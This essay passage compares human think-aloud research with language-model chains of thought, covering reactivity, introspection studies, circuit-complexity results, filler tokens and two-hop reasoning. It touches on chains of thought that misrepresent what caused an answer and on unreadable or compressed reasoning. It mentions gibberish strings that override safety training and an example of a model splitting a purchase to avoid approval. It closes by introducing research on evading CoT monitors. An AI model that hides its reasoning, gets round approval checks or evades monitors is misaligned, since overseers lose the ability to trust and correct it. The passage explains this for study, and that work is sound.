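Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If someone mentions a plan, that is evidence that they had it, but someone who doesn't mention a plan may still have had one.

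The thoughts people mention do tend to match what they do. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated a rule before placing each card, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is strong evidence that stated rules are connected to behaviour, but weaker evidence about how people sort cards in silence, because someone who has just announced a rule may feel bound to follow it.

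### Does talking change the thinking?

Reactivity occurs when having to report on a task changes how someone does it. Researchers usually test for it by comparing people who think aloud with people who work silently. In 1973, for example, Karpf gave both groups problems in which they had to discover which feature distinguished two letters. The groups solved about equally many, but the people who talked took about 50% longer. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this result, because the letters were pictures that participants had to put into words.

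Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran a stricter test. Each of their 24 participants did four kinds of task, with a different reporting condition for each. The tasks were solving anagrams, adding three three-digit numbers, completing visual patterns, and choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff. One choice was between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The second has a slightly higher expected payoff, about $2.32 against $2.21, but working that out takes awkward multiplication.

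Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. It did not significantly change accuracy on the other two tasks, although people took 44% longer on the anagrams.

The result for addition is consistent with Ericsson and Simon's theory. They had warned that talking might interfere when a task already fills short-term memory, as holding partial sums in mind does. The result for gambles is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the numbers were easy to say and the instructions were proper, so thinking aloud should not have changed accuracy. Russo and colleagues suggest that people may have worked more carefully because someone was listening, or that hearing the partial results helped them remember. They also expected thinking aloud to affect performance on the visual patterns, since people had to translate them into words, but found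 no significant effect.

Only six people did each task in each condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But Russo and colleagues seem right to recommend including a silent group in every study, because no one can yet be sure from theory alone that talking will leave a task unchanged.

The largest body of evidence is more favourable to thinking aloud. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change performance, generally for the better. Both kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

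This supports the distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them, which Ericsson, one of the three authors, had helped propose three decades earlier. But the average effect can be near zero even when talking affects individual tasks. Russo and colleagues found that it helped with one task and hurt another, and effects like these can cancel out. People may also change their method and still get the same number of answers right.

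Insight problems, which people often solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way, are a plausible exception. One example is making a triangle of ten coins point in the opposite direction by moving only three. In 1993 Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported that putting thoughts into words made people worse at insight problems but not at problems they could solve step by step. They argued that insight depends partly on processes people cannot report, and that talking disrupts those processes.

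Ericsson (2002) discussed this kind of interference within the framework he had developed with Simon, and contrasted procedures that let people express their thoughts freely with other reporting procedures. That distinction would explain the harm if it came only from describing or explaining, but it is less convincing where people were simply asked to think aloud. In a 1937 study of block puzzles, Durkin found that solutions that seemed sudden had developed gradually in the protocols. A protocol can therefore record some of the thinking that leads to an insight, even if talking makes the insight less likely.

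### Asking people what caused their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known challenge to self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, using studies that did not involve thinking aloud. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that people asked why they did something report what would plausibly cause such behaviour. Their answers are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

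In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They tended to choose pairs further to the right, with shares of roughly 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. When asked for their reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it had affected them, almost all said no.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may habitually look at everything before they choose, which would favour whatever they see last. However, *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred items in the middle.

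The experiment is convincing evidence that position affected the group, but weaker evidence about any one shopper. With no position effect, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen the right-most pair, and about 21 did. Nobody can tell which of the 21 would have chosen it anyway, so some may have been correct to deny that position influenced them. Any who said their pair was better quality were wrong, because the pairs did not differ in quality.

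Another experiment gives better evidence about where the explanations come from. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Students who had not read it were shown it afterwards and predicted almost the same effect. The readers' explanations therefore need not have come from remembering how the description affected them.

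Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their findings. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they admitted that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also accepted that people might be more accurate if a researcher interrupted them during a decision or told them beforehand to pay attention to their thoughts.

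### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness demonstrates this more directly, because individual people give reasons that cannot be true. In a study reported in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice.

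Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had, so those details could not have been the reason for the original choice.

Nothing in these explanations showed that they weren't the real reasons for the choice. People gave them fluently and apparently sincerely within seconds of choosing, so even a confident, prompt explanation can be wrong. The participants may still have had good reasons for their original choice, but forgotten them or never put them into words. With a photograph in front of them, they could easily find new ones.

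### What the two sides agree on

In a 1980 paper, Ericsson and Simon accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but disagreed with them about what the findings implied. Many of the studies asked people to infer a cause after the event, when they had little reason to search their memories. For example, someone asked why they accepted more electric shock than average is likely to offer a theory, because they don't know what the average was and never compared themselves with it while deciding.

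The same applies to the stocking study. The effect of position appears only when a researcher compares many shoppers' choices, and no shopper made that comparison. A shopper thinking aloud might have said that the last pair felt smoother. That remark would have accurately reported a thought, even though the stockings were identical and position had produced the impression. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection misunderstand what introspection should be expected to reveal.

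Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they can often report intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that this is very close to their own list of what people can say aloud. Under both accounts, someone can report thinking "this one feels smoother" without knowing what made it feel that way.

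The reply is strongest against questions asked long after the event, or about comparisons that people never made. Choice blindness studies are harder to dismiss because of delay, since people are questioned almost at once, but they are still asked for a reason rather than for the thoughts that came before the choice. Russo and colleagues found that asking for those earlier thoughts has its own problems. Immediately after solving a visual pattern, people who saw only their answer reported 4.6 thoughts on average, while people who had thought aloud reported 17.7. After the addition task, people who were shown the problem again reported more of the early steps than those who had talked while adding. They may have worked out some of those steps again, although people adding aloud may also have left some out.

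Ericsson and Simon's theory has a weakness of its own. When a report turns out to be wrong, they can say that the person never attended to the information, but this explains the error only if there is independent evidence of what the person attended to. Often there is none. They conceded that they could only speculate about what people attended to in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Researchers can partly infer this by working out which intermediate results a task requires, or by recording eye movements. But a choice between stockings or between faces may have no required steps.

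### Analysing thousands of protocols

The method became less popular in cognitive psychology partly because it was laborious. Classic studies often had only a handful of participants, since trained coders had to go through each transcript by hand. Language models can now automate much of that work.

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 4, 7 and 9, for example, a player can add 9 + 7 to 2 × 4. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had considered, much like the graphs Newell and Simon drew by hand.

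Two researchers also coded 50 transcripts, which took each of them over eight hours on average. At that rate, all 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. The model coded the full set in under two hours for $74. It agreed with the human coders less closely than they agreed with each other, but its graphs were similar enough to theirs to be useful for studying patterns across many people, though less reliable for drawing conclusions about what one person was thinking.

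Another 60 people played silently and solved 53% of their problems. People thinking aloud solved 49% of the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance, and took about seven seconds longer per problem. Both groups found the same problems hard, which suggests that talking did not greatly change how people approached the game. But the silent group was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. The researchers also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded trials because the players had said nothing relevant, so the remaining protocols over-represent people who are willing and able to talk while they calculate.

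The transcripts show where players got stuck. Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, against 59% of the others. In 47% of the failures on division problems, the graph contained no attempt at division. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that many players failed because they never considered dividing. This is plausible, since players rarely mentioned division on any problem, but some may have thought of it and rejected the idea without saying so.

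Other researchers have used think-aloud transcripts to predict decisions. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (Xie, Xiong and Wilson, 2025) presents 44,038 transcripts the researchers collected of people thinking aloud about risky choices, each paired with the choice the person made. Language models that used the transcripts predicted behaviour better than established psychological models and neural networks. They could also make predictions about new people from a few examples.

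So the speech contains information that past choices alone do not provide, but people may still have been wrong about what caused their decisions. Someone who says that the safe option looks better has nearly announced their choice, and a model can predict the choice from that remark even if the remark doesn't explain what made the option look better. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers might have been just as predictable if they had talked while comparing the stockings.

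In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) pursued Newell and Simon's original aim of explaining how people think, rather than only predicting what they do. They had a language model write small programs to explain how each of 72 people chose between gambles, first from the choices alone and then from the choices and think-aloud transcripts together. The researchers tested every program on choices the language model had not seen when writing it.

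The transcripts led to a better-fitting program for about 60% of the participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69% of them, the best program also belonged to a different family. Many people who had seemed to compare the values of the two options directly now seemed to weigh each option's gains, losses and probabilities before comparing them. Choices alone often cannot distinguish these strategies, because both can lead to the same decision.

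The better predictions are good reason to think the transcripts carried useful information about the process. The change of family is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues do not report how often repeating the search with only the choices would also have led to a different family. Some of the changes may therefore reflect the instability of the search. A stronger test would use each program to predict something other than choices, such as how long a person takes or which figures they look at first.

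## How far does the comparison with thinking aloud carry over to a language model?

The name "chain of thought" compares a model's text to a person's thinking. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the steps looked like a written solution, but they chose the name because the text "mimics a step-by-step thought process" and because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer. Their example of human thinking is someone working out how many flowers Jane has left. After giving 2 to her mother she has 10, after giving 3 to her father she has 7, so the answer is 7. Few people think in such orderly sentences. Ericsson and Simon's typical participant, multiplying 24 by 36, said "carry the 2" and "fourteen". Wei and colleagues also wrote the worked examples in their main prompt by hand, so the models were imitating a written solution rather than a record of someone thinking.

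In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) calls chain of thought "at least analogous" to thinking out loud, in which the steps people speak feed back into their reasoning. Chalmers adds that thinking out loud often, but not always, gives some insight into how people reason.

Chalmers would like AI systems to have what he calls a thought log, a running record of what the system treats as true, its goals and the probabilities it assigns. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". The role a statement plays also matters. A bank's model might represent "one group is often refused loans" as a fact about the world or as a goal. A chain of thought is already in sentences, and it sometimes states goals and probabilities, so at best it could serve as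 a thought log.

A chain of thought can show how a language model reaches its decisions only if the written steps accurately reflect steps in its internal reasoning. Chalmers doubts that they reliably do. Chains of thought are often inaccurate about the reasons for an answer, and they probably omit a great deal. They are also of little use for systems that don't reason in text. Such a system can produce a chain of thought on request, but the text plays no part in its decisions, so there is even less reason to expect it to match the internal reasoning. The comparison with thinking aloud makes it reasonable to hope that the steps are accurate, but it isn't evidence that they are.

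### The case against calling it thought

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison and want researchers to stop calling a model's chain of thought "reasoning" or "thinking". They prefer the neutral term "derivational trace" for any text that a person, a conventional program or a language model produces on the way to a solution.

Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" partway through a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just understood something. The researchers argue that a model has no comparable internal state to change, since each forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its input.

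Nothing carries over between a language model's passes except the text and what the network computes from it. But this doesn't settle why a model writes "aha" in its chain of thought. The network may have detected an error in an earlier line, which made the word likely, or it may have followed a pattern in its training text, where people often write "aha" at about that point. A reader can't tell which from the word alone.

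Kambhampati and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. Models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce "cultural routines" such as "hmm" and "wait a minute" without doing what people do when they use those words. Any match between the text and the model's computation may be a coincidence.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that the text works as an addition to the prompt. Suppose T is a task and A is some extra text. For a given model, there may be an A that makes a correct solution more likely:

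P(correct solution given T + A) > P(correct solution given T)

On this account, training teaches the model to supply a useful A for each task, and A does not have to make sense to a person. This has some precedent, because certain strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim less than their paper's tone suggests. They accept that a trace can be meaningful, but argue that users can't rely on it. They exempt instructions that a model sends to other software, which that software must be able to process. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which models trained on wrong or irrelevant steps still solved problems.

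Some researchers judge a chain of thought by whether its steps lead logically to the answer, but psychologists don't judge think-aloud protocols this way. If a student says that 6 times 4 is 26 and gets the wrong total, the step is invalid, but the transcript accurately records the mistake and explains the result. An invalid step in a model's chain of thought is a sign of a poor record only when the model did not use that step, for instance when it gives a correct answer that contradicts the step.

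They advise checking the answer instead of trusting the steps. This works well for a maze or an equation. It helps less when a model splits a $900 purchase into two orders to avoid needing approval, because each order looks acceptable on its own.

### Four conditions for an informative report

Psychologists trust a think-aloud protocol only under certain conditions. The table compares them with what happens in a language model.

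| Condition | In a think-aloud study | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The report covers what the person is attending to | People voice some of the few items in short-term memory | Researchers know of no equivalent store |
| The report happens during the task | Speech accompanies the thinking | The text comes before the answer, but the model may have settled the answer earlier |
| Nobody asks for an explanation | Instructions and practice problems discourage explaining | Raw reasoning comes closer to this than prompted steps or summaries |
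| Reporting does not change the process | Researchers compare talkers with a silent group | The text is meant to change what happens next |

The first condition matters most, because the human theory uses short-term memory to explain why people can report a thought and to predict which thoughts they will report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 may say 315 (7 × 45) because they have to keep it in mind. When a model writes 315, its activations may also contain other partial results and a guess at the final answer, 765. No established theory predicts which of these will appear in the text.

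Engineers use the word "attention" for the operation that lets a layer draw on earlier tokens, but this operation runs many times in parallel in each layer and doesn't single out a few items for the model to report. The closest thing a model has to a short-term memory is the text itself. A person thinking aloud says 315 because it is already in memory, whereas 315 enters the model's memory when the model writes it.

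The rule that a protocol is fairly reliable for what it does contain is weaker for a language model. A person who mentions a plan unprompted very probably has it in mind, but a model may mention a plan either because it has one or because plans usually appear at that point in similar texts.

The second condition may only appear to hold. If the model settled on its answer while reading the question, the whole chain of thought comes too late to record how it chose.

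How well a text meets the third condition depends on the kind of text. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classified steps using a scheme from education that runs from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in models' internal reasoning but only 5.4% of those in the solutions they then presented, where remembering and applying together accounted for nearly three quarters. The raw reasoning therefore reads more like thinking aloud, while the presented solution reads more like an explanation. Because the classification covers only the writing, it does not establish that either text matches the model's computation.

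An audience can change what people say when they think aloud, even if nobody asks them to explain themselves. Ericsson and Simon point out that a chess player who thought aloud during a match would give away their plans, and that a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten patients. Researchers therefore recreate the task without the opponent or the patient. Developers can't always remove the audience for a model, because people or monitoring software may read its reasoning, and training can make what it writes depend on how they react.

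### Text that does part of the work

The review of 94 studies found that thinking aloud has almost no average effect on people's performance. Written steps, however, more than doubled the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' largest language models on hard word problems, which is extreme reactivity by the psychologists' standard.

But psychologists worry about reactivity because they want to know how people think silently. An overseer who wants to know how a model decides while it writes out its reasoning doesn't have this problem, because there is no silent process to compare it with. If the same model answers without writing out its reasoning, though, its earlier chains of thought are poor evidence of how it decides. Chalmers doubts, for the same reason, that chains of thought are good evidence about systems that never reason in text.

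The text a model writes feeds back into its later passes, so it can influence the answer. But *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that those passes may not use the text, and that the text may be wrong or may misrepresent what caused the answer.

Chance also affects what a model writes. Suppose a model working on a word problem gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%. The software may pick "subtract", and the model then has to continue from a step it rated less likely. A person who says the wrong word usually still has the right thought in mind and can continue from that thought. The model may also recover, because later passes can use the activations from before the mistake, but the wrong word is now part of their input.

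Because a language model takes its own written steps as input, researchers can change a step, run the model again from that point and see whether the answer changes. Psychologists cannot do this with a person thinking aloud, because they cannot replace what the person has already said and have them continue as if they had said something else.

Another difference is that much of a language model's training text is finished prose, such as articles, textbooks and worked solutions, which leaves out most of the false starts. Recordings of people thinking aloud are rare by comparison. Ericsson and Simon argue that people who explain their thinking tend to adopt more orderly methods, because these are easier to communicate. A model that learns from explanations may therefore learn an order of steps that their writers did not follow when they solved the problem. Later training on outcomes rewards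 whatever text leads to correct answers. This can bring back false starts and checks, but it does not show the model how people think.

### Scratch paper, tools and witnesses

Other comparisons lead to different expectations about when a model's chain of thought is informative. Suppose a model must recommend one of three builders for a roof repair. It adds travel costs to each quote, writes that the second builder is now the cheapest, and recommends that one.

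Someone multiplying 24 by 36 on scratch paper writes down 144 and 720 to keep track of them. If a chain of thought is like this, it should show the results that the model needs later and can't easily work out without writing, which in the example are the three totals. Someone could test this by changing a total and seeing whether the recommendation changes. But the model doesn't need to write down a preference for a familiar company name, so the reader shouldn't expect to find one in the text.

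Wei and colleagues' results fit this comparison fairly well. Replacing the steps with a row of dots did not help, so the content of the steps mattered. Three people wrote their own versions of the worked examples, and one of them added a terser version. The scores varied, but every version beat prompts without steps by a wide margin, so the steps did not need a particular style, just as notes on scratch paper don't.

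In 1998 Peter Smagorinsky drew on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky to challenge Ericsson and Simon's view of think-aloud protocols. In a summary in Mind, Culture, and Activity's *Abstracts* (1998), he describes speech as "a tool that potentially enables changes in consciousness". On this view, putting a thought into words can develop it.

Ericsson and Simon replied that this was true of speech meant for other people, and that Smagorinsky's examples included such speech. They pointed out that Vygotsky had also distinguished inner speech, which is fragmentary, from speech that others can follow. They agreed that putting thoughts into words can be useful, and noted that many scientists consider writing the most effective way to develop ideas, because they can criticise an idea once it is on paper.

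Whichever side was right about people, Smagorinsky's description suits language models better, because their text is there to affect what they write next. On that description, the text about the builders may help explain how the model reached its recommendation. Writing down the travel costs may even be why they affected it. But the text would be weak evidence of what the model favoured before it started writing, and a different opening sentence might have led it to recommend another builder.

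In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner explores the related idea that language models, as components of larger systems, could play some of the roles inner speech plays in human development and problem-solving. The proposal therefore supports a similarity between what a model's text does and what inner speech does, but it does not imply that the text reports thoughts the model already had.

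Someone who accepts a witness's account assumes that the witness was in a position to know and is being honest. Treated as testimony, the builder text shows that price decided the matter only if the model can detect what drives its recommendations and tends to report it accurately. The way models generate text guarantees neither, so a reader would need to know how accurate such statements had been in cases where someone could check them.

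This comparison fits an explanation written for a user better than raw reasoning, which often isn't addressed to anyone. Similarly, Kambhampati and colleagues exclude explanations given afterwards from their argument because people give such explanations to teach or convince someone.

Scratch paper is the most useful of these comparisons for long calculations and plans, because researchers can draw testable predictions from it. It is least useful for quick choices that need no intermediate steps. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made such a choice when they picked a pair of stockings, and their explanations were unreliable too.

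### Human and model transcripts side by side

Researchers have begun to analyse models' reasoning with methods developed for studying people. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of videotape of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and divided their work into episodes such as analysing, exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied these categories to 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 mathematics problems. GPT-5 labelled the sentences, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a test set.

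The reasoning models tended to analyse first, carry out calculations in the middle and check their work more towards the end. The version of Microsoft's Phi-4 trained for reasoning spent about 12% of its text exploring possible approaches and 38% carrying them out. For the ordinary version, the figures were 0.2% and 64%. Training for reasoning therefore seems to make the text look more like a person's work on a hard problem. But the study did not apply the same labels to new human transcripts, so it can't show how close the resemblance is. The labels also depend partly on wording, and a model can write "maybe" without considering an alternative.

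Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared model text directly with human speech. They used 630 remarks from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. For each remark, they asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. In one condition they gave the model only the previous remark, and in another they added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

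The researchers scored similarity in meaning from 0 (no measurable similarity) to 1 (the closest possible match). The average was 0.16 with little context and 0.19 with more. When a student said only "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step", and worked through the whole problem.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well one student could predict another's remarks. A more informative result is that the model's remarks were closer in meaning to what came before than the students' own next remarks were, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more. The students jumped between ideas in a way the model did not. The model also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, while its average prediction was 69% with little context and 83% with more.

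Borchers and colleagues suggest several causes. Models learn largely from solutions written by experts. They lack the limits on working memory and attention that make people pause or break off, and they do not feel the frustration and self-doubt that novices often voice. They also do not gradually come to understand the subject while solving a problem, as students do. These causes are plausible, but the experiment did not separate them. It also tested how well GPT-4.1 imitates a student rather than how it solves problems itself, so a poor imitation might not reveal anything about how the model reasons.

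Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, avoided this difficulty by giving people and models the same 30 problems to solve for themselves. The problems ranged from story problems with a definite answer to open-ended case studies. People recruited online produced 1,346 think-aloud transcripts, and 15 models produced 450. GPT-4.1 scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on 28 features of reasoning, such as logical coherence, checking and awareness of one's own limits, and the researchers adjusted the scores for transcript length.

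Every feature of the human transcripts also appeared in the models' text, where 25 of the 28 were more common. One problem concerned a friend who takes a day or two to answer messages. A participant said the delay hurt because prompt replies were important to them. The model Olmo reached the same diagnosis, but it wrote more than twice as much and analysed "the situation the user described" from the outside. The researchers warn that people leave practised steps unsaid, so some of the difference may come from what people said rather than how they thought.

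More importantly for anyone reading the text, a model that has gone wrong can still write a clear and orderly argument, whereas a confused person often sounds confused. People's coherence score averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while the models' score fell by only 0.18, from 1.94. People who went wrong also talked more about their own limits, saying for example that they were not good at this type of problem.

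Part of this gap may come from the study's design. Its averages imply that people solved just under 40% of the problems and the models nearly 80%, so the unsuccessful human transcripts probably include many from people who were completely lost or had stopped trying. GPT-4.1 was also comparing automatic transcripts of speech with fluent prose, which may have made the models look more coherent. The models were open-weight, had at most 70 billion weights, and were far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

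Even so, the models' incorrect answers showed some signs of failure. The share of the reasoning devoted to checking individual steps fell by 71%, and the share devoted to judging overall progress fell by 44%. A reader looking for hesitation, as one might with a person, would probably miss these failures. Unchecked calculations would be a better sign, at least for models like these, although a missing check does not prove that an answer is wrong.

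## Does a model need to write its steps down?

If a model could not reach its answer without a chain of thought, the chain would be worth reading even if it had nothing in common with human thinking. According to the argument from necessity, a transformer has too few layers to carry out a long series of dependent steps in one pass, so it must do part of the work in the text. Theorists have proved versions of this claim, but their proofs do not show where a real model's limit lies, and that limit changed a lot in 2026.

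### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time. A model reads the list of swaps and has to name the cup that ends up second. It might write out the order after each swap.

| Places swapped | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
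| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 2 and 5 | E A D B C |

The answer is A. The model needs only the row above and the next swap to write each row. A thousand swaps would take more rows, but no row would be harder to write than these.

If the model has to answer at once, all the swaps must fit into one forward pass. A network that handled one swap per layer would quickly run out of layers. But each layer works on all the tokens of the prompt at the same time, so the network can combine neighbouring swaps before it knows where any cup is. Together, the first two swaps in the table exchange places 1 and 3 and places 2 and 5, whichever cups are there. Combining all six swaps takes three rounds, which reduce them to three, then two, then one. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

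So the problem needs fewer sequential steps than it seems to. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same. For four cups or fewer, mathematicians know a shortcut that handles a list of any length in a fixed number of rounds. For five, complexity theorists believe no such shortcut exists, but this depends on a conjecture about circuits.

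### What written steps add

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve. These circuits are networks of simple switches, some of which turn on when enough of their inputs are on. A circuit for longer inputs may have more switches but not more layers.

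*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyzes how much a transformer gains by writing tokens before answering. The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length, n. Some results assume a slight change to the standard transformer design.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of fixed depth can solve |
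| About log n, or ten for an input of 1,000 tokens | Slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Also any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The five cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track their order through any number of swaps. A transformer that writes about one token per swap can do the same. A transformer that writes enough can in principle solve every problem that can be solved in polynomial time, which is the theorists' usual standard for what a computer can solve efficiently.

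Guhao Feng, Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of analysis to long arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations from school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. To answer such problems directly, a transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial as the problems got longer. A transformer of fixed size can solve them if it writes out the working in ordinary notation. The small transformers they trained learned to write correct solutions but not to predict the answers directly.

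In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the most general version, proving that with T written steps, a transformer can do the work of any circuit that has T gates. They also tested shallow transformers on combining rearrangements of five objects, a more general form of the cup problem. The models were much more accurate when they wrote down intermediate results.

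All these theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they do not give the number of swaps at which a network with 100 layers will fail. Ten rounds of combining would be enough for a thousand swaps. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist. Training may never find those weights, so a real network may fail long before its theoretical limit. A developer cannot work out from the number of layers alone which tasks will require a model to write down its steps.

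### Tokens that nobody can read

The theorems also do not require the written tokens to make sense to anyone. A model could number the 120 possible orders of the cups and write only the numbers. The calculation would still work, but a reader without the numbering could not follow it. In Li, Liu and colleagues' proof, the transformer writes down the value of each gate in the circuit in turn, so its chain of thought is a row of ones and zeros. Feng, Zhang and colleagues' transformer writes readable equations, but only because the researchers chose that notation.

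So even when a model must write its steps down, whether people can read them depends on its training. Korbak and colleagues rely on the habits that models pick up from human text, which have held up fairly well so far. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI could generally understand the reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

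Wei and colleagues used a row of dots to test whether tokens with no content would also help LaMDA, and they did not. The design of the network explains part of this result. A written 3 can carry the result of a subtraction from the top of the network back to the bottom, but a dot carries nothing, because it is the same whatever the network has computed. Dots give a network room to do more work in parallel, but not to do more steps in sequence.

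For some problems, a model needs only the extra computation that the dots allow, not written steps. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) used such a problem in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. In a simplified version, the model reads a list of digits and decides whether any three add up to a multiple of ten. For the list 3, 8, 4, 1, 9 the answer is yes, because 3, 8 and 9 make 20. There are ten pairs to check, and no check depends on another, so the network can check different pairs at different dots. At one dot it can add 3 and 8 and look for a 9, and at the next it can add 3 and 4 and look for another 3.

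Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 34 million weights, on problems like this. On the longer lists, it solved nearly all of them when it wrote dots first, compared with about two thirds when it answered immediately. Its output in the first case was a row of dots followed by the answer.

Getting the model to use the dots took special training. Half of the training examples had dots, and the other half had written steps that broke the problem into independent checks. When Pfau and colleagues used steps that depended on earlier steps instead, the model did not learn to use the dots. Ordinary training text rarely breaks problems into independent checks, which may be why LaMDA gained nothing. Later models seem to need less help. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in December 2025 that filler such as a long sequence of consecutive numbers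 modestly improved some recent models' scores on competition mathematics without special training.

These results weaken the argument from dependence more than the argument from necessity. In a standard transformer, filler cannot replace a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, so a model that needs such a series still has to write some kind of information into its text.

### Two facts in a row

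The shortest possible series of reasoning steps has two. Asking for the capital of the country where a certain person lives is a two-hop question, because answering it requires finding the country first and then its capital. If models could not answer even two-hop questions without writing out the steps, they would have to work out nearly all complicated plans in the text.

Earlier studies gave mixed results, partly because models are trained on so much text. A model that correctly names the birthplace of a famous singer's husband may have learned it directly from an article about the singer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts whose combinations could not have appeared in any existing text.

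The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing the intermediate step, though they could succeed when one of the facts was real. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Arlen Voss lives in Portugal may be able to name the capital of the country where Voss lives without first writing "Portugal". But if the country and capital it learned in training are also invented, the model will fail unless it writes the country's name.

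The order of the layers is one possible explanation. The network may find the country only in a fairly high layer, above the layers that could have supplied the capital. Once the country's name is written down, the next pass can use it from the lowest layer. Real facts appear in many texts, so training may store them in more places. Balesni and colleagues more cautiously conclude that memorised answers can make a model look better at unwritten reasoning than it is, and that artificial experiments can make it look worse, because no leading model learns its facts from a small set of invented documents. Success in such experiments is therefore firm evidence that models can combine facts in their activations, while failure is weaker evidence of a limit.

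### When the reasoning does the work

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2025) based a monitoring experiment on the necessity argument. They distinguished post-hoc rationalisation from reasoning the model needed to compute its answer.

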